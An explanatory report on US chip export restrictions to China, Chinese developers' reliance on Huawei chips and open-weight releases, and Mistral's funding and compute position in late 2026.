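### The bills in Congress and Huawei's chips

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December three more restrictions cleared the last committee obstacle to their inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

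| Bill | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and limit remote access to chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Restrict more of the equipment that China buys to make its own chips |

The remote-access part of the AI Overwatch Act would give a firmer legal basis to a restriction that BIS already imposes by rule. Foreign competition is one reason for the bills' progress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how support in both parties also grew after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's ties to a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence.

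Legal sales of high-end chips in China have also stopped. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the three months to October.

That leaves Huawei. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to run on its Ascend processors. Domestic chips can handle inference more easily than pre-training, which ties thousands of chips together for weeks. A company can divide inference among many small groups of chips, so a failure in one group doesn't stop the others. Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and he calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance.

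Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen for now, but he expects Chinese developers to become less exposed to American decisions later. If he is right, the controls will slow foreign rivals over the next few years and leave the United States with less influence over them afterwards.

### Closing the models

In July, as Washington threatened sanctions over K3, Beijing was considering whether to retaliate by restricting overseas users' access to Chinese models, according to The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, thought China might eventually reconsider open releases of its most advanced models, but would need a strong reason to do so. Moonshot has since published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro, so Beijing has not imposed a general ban on open releases. Even under a ban, people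 who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

Developers may close more models for commercial reasons than because of the government. Alibaba returned to a closed preview for Qwen4-Max. It runs a large cloud business, so it can sell a closed model on its own machines and keep the revenue.

A startup like Moonshot has less choice, because if it stopped publishing weights, it would have to serve every customer itself. It ran short of chips in July and may now be unable to rent them abroad. The new US rule therefore gives smaller Chinese developers another reason to keep publishing weights, at least if they want customers outside China.

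### Mistral

Mistral competes with both American and Chinese developers. Like the Chinese developers, it publishes its weights, but it can buy Nvidia chips freely, so money limits it more than export controls do. The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026. Large 3 had come out on 2 December 2025, so Mistral took about 11 months between generations, close to the American pace.

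Mistral's funding is small by American standards. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. It aims to have 200 megawatts of computing in Europe by the end of 2027, about a tenth of what OpenAI was using two years earlier.

Because Mistral has so much less computing power, it is unlikely to win customers who want the most capable model, and those who want the cheapest can download a Chinese one. It appeals more to European governments and companies that want to run AI on local machines with a local supplier. Washington's abrupt withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 probably strengthened that appeal. But Mistral's data centre runs on Nvidia chips, so it too depends on American export policy.
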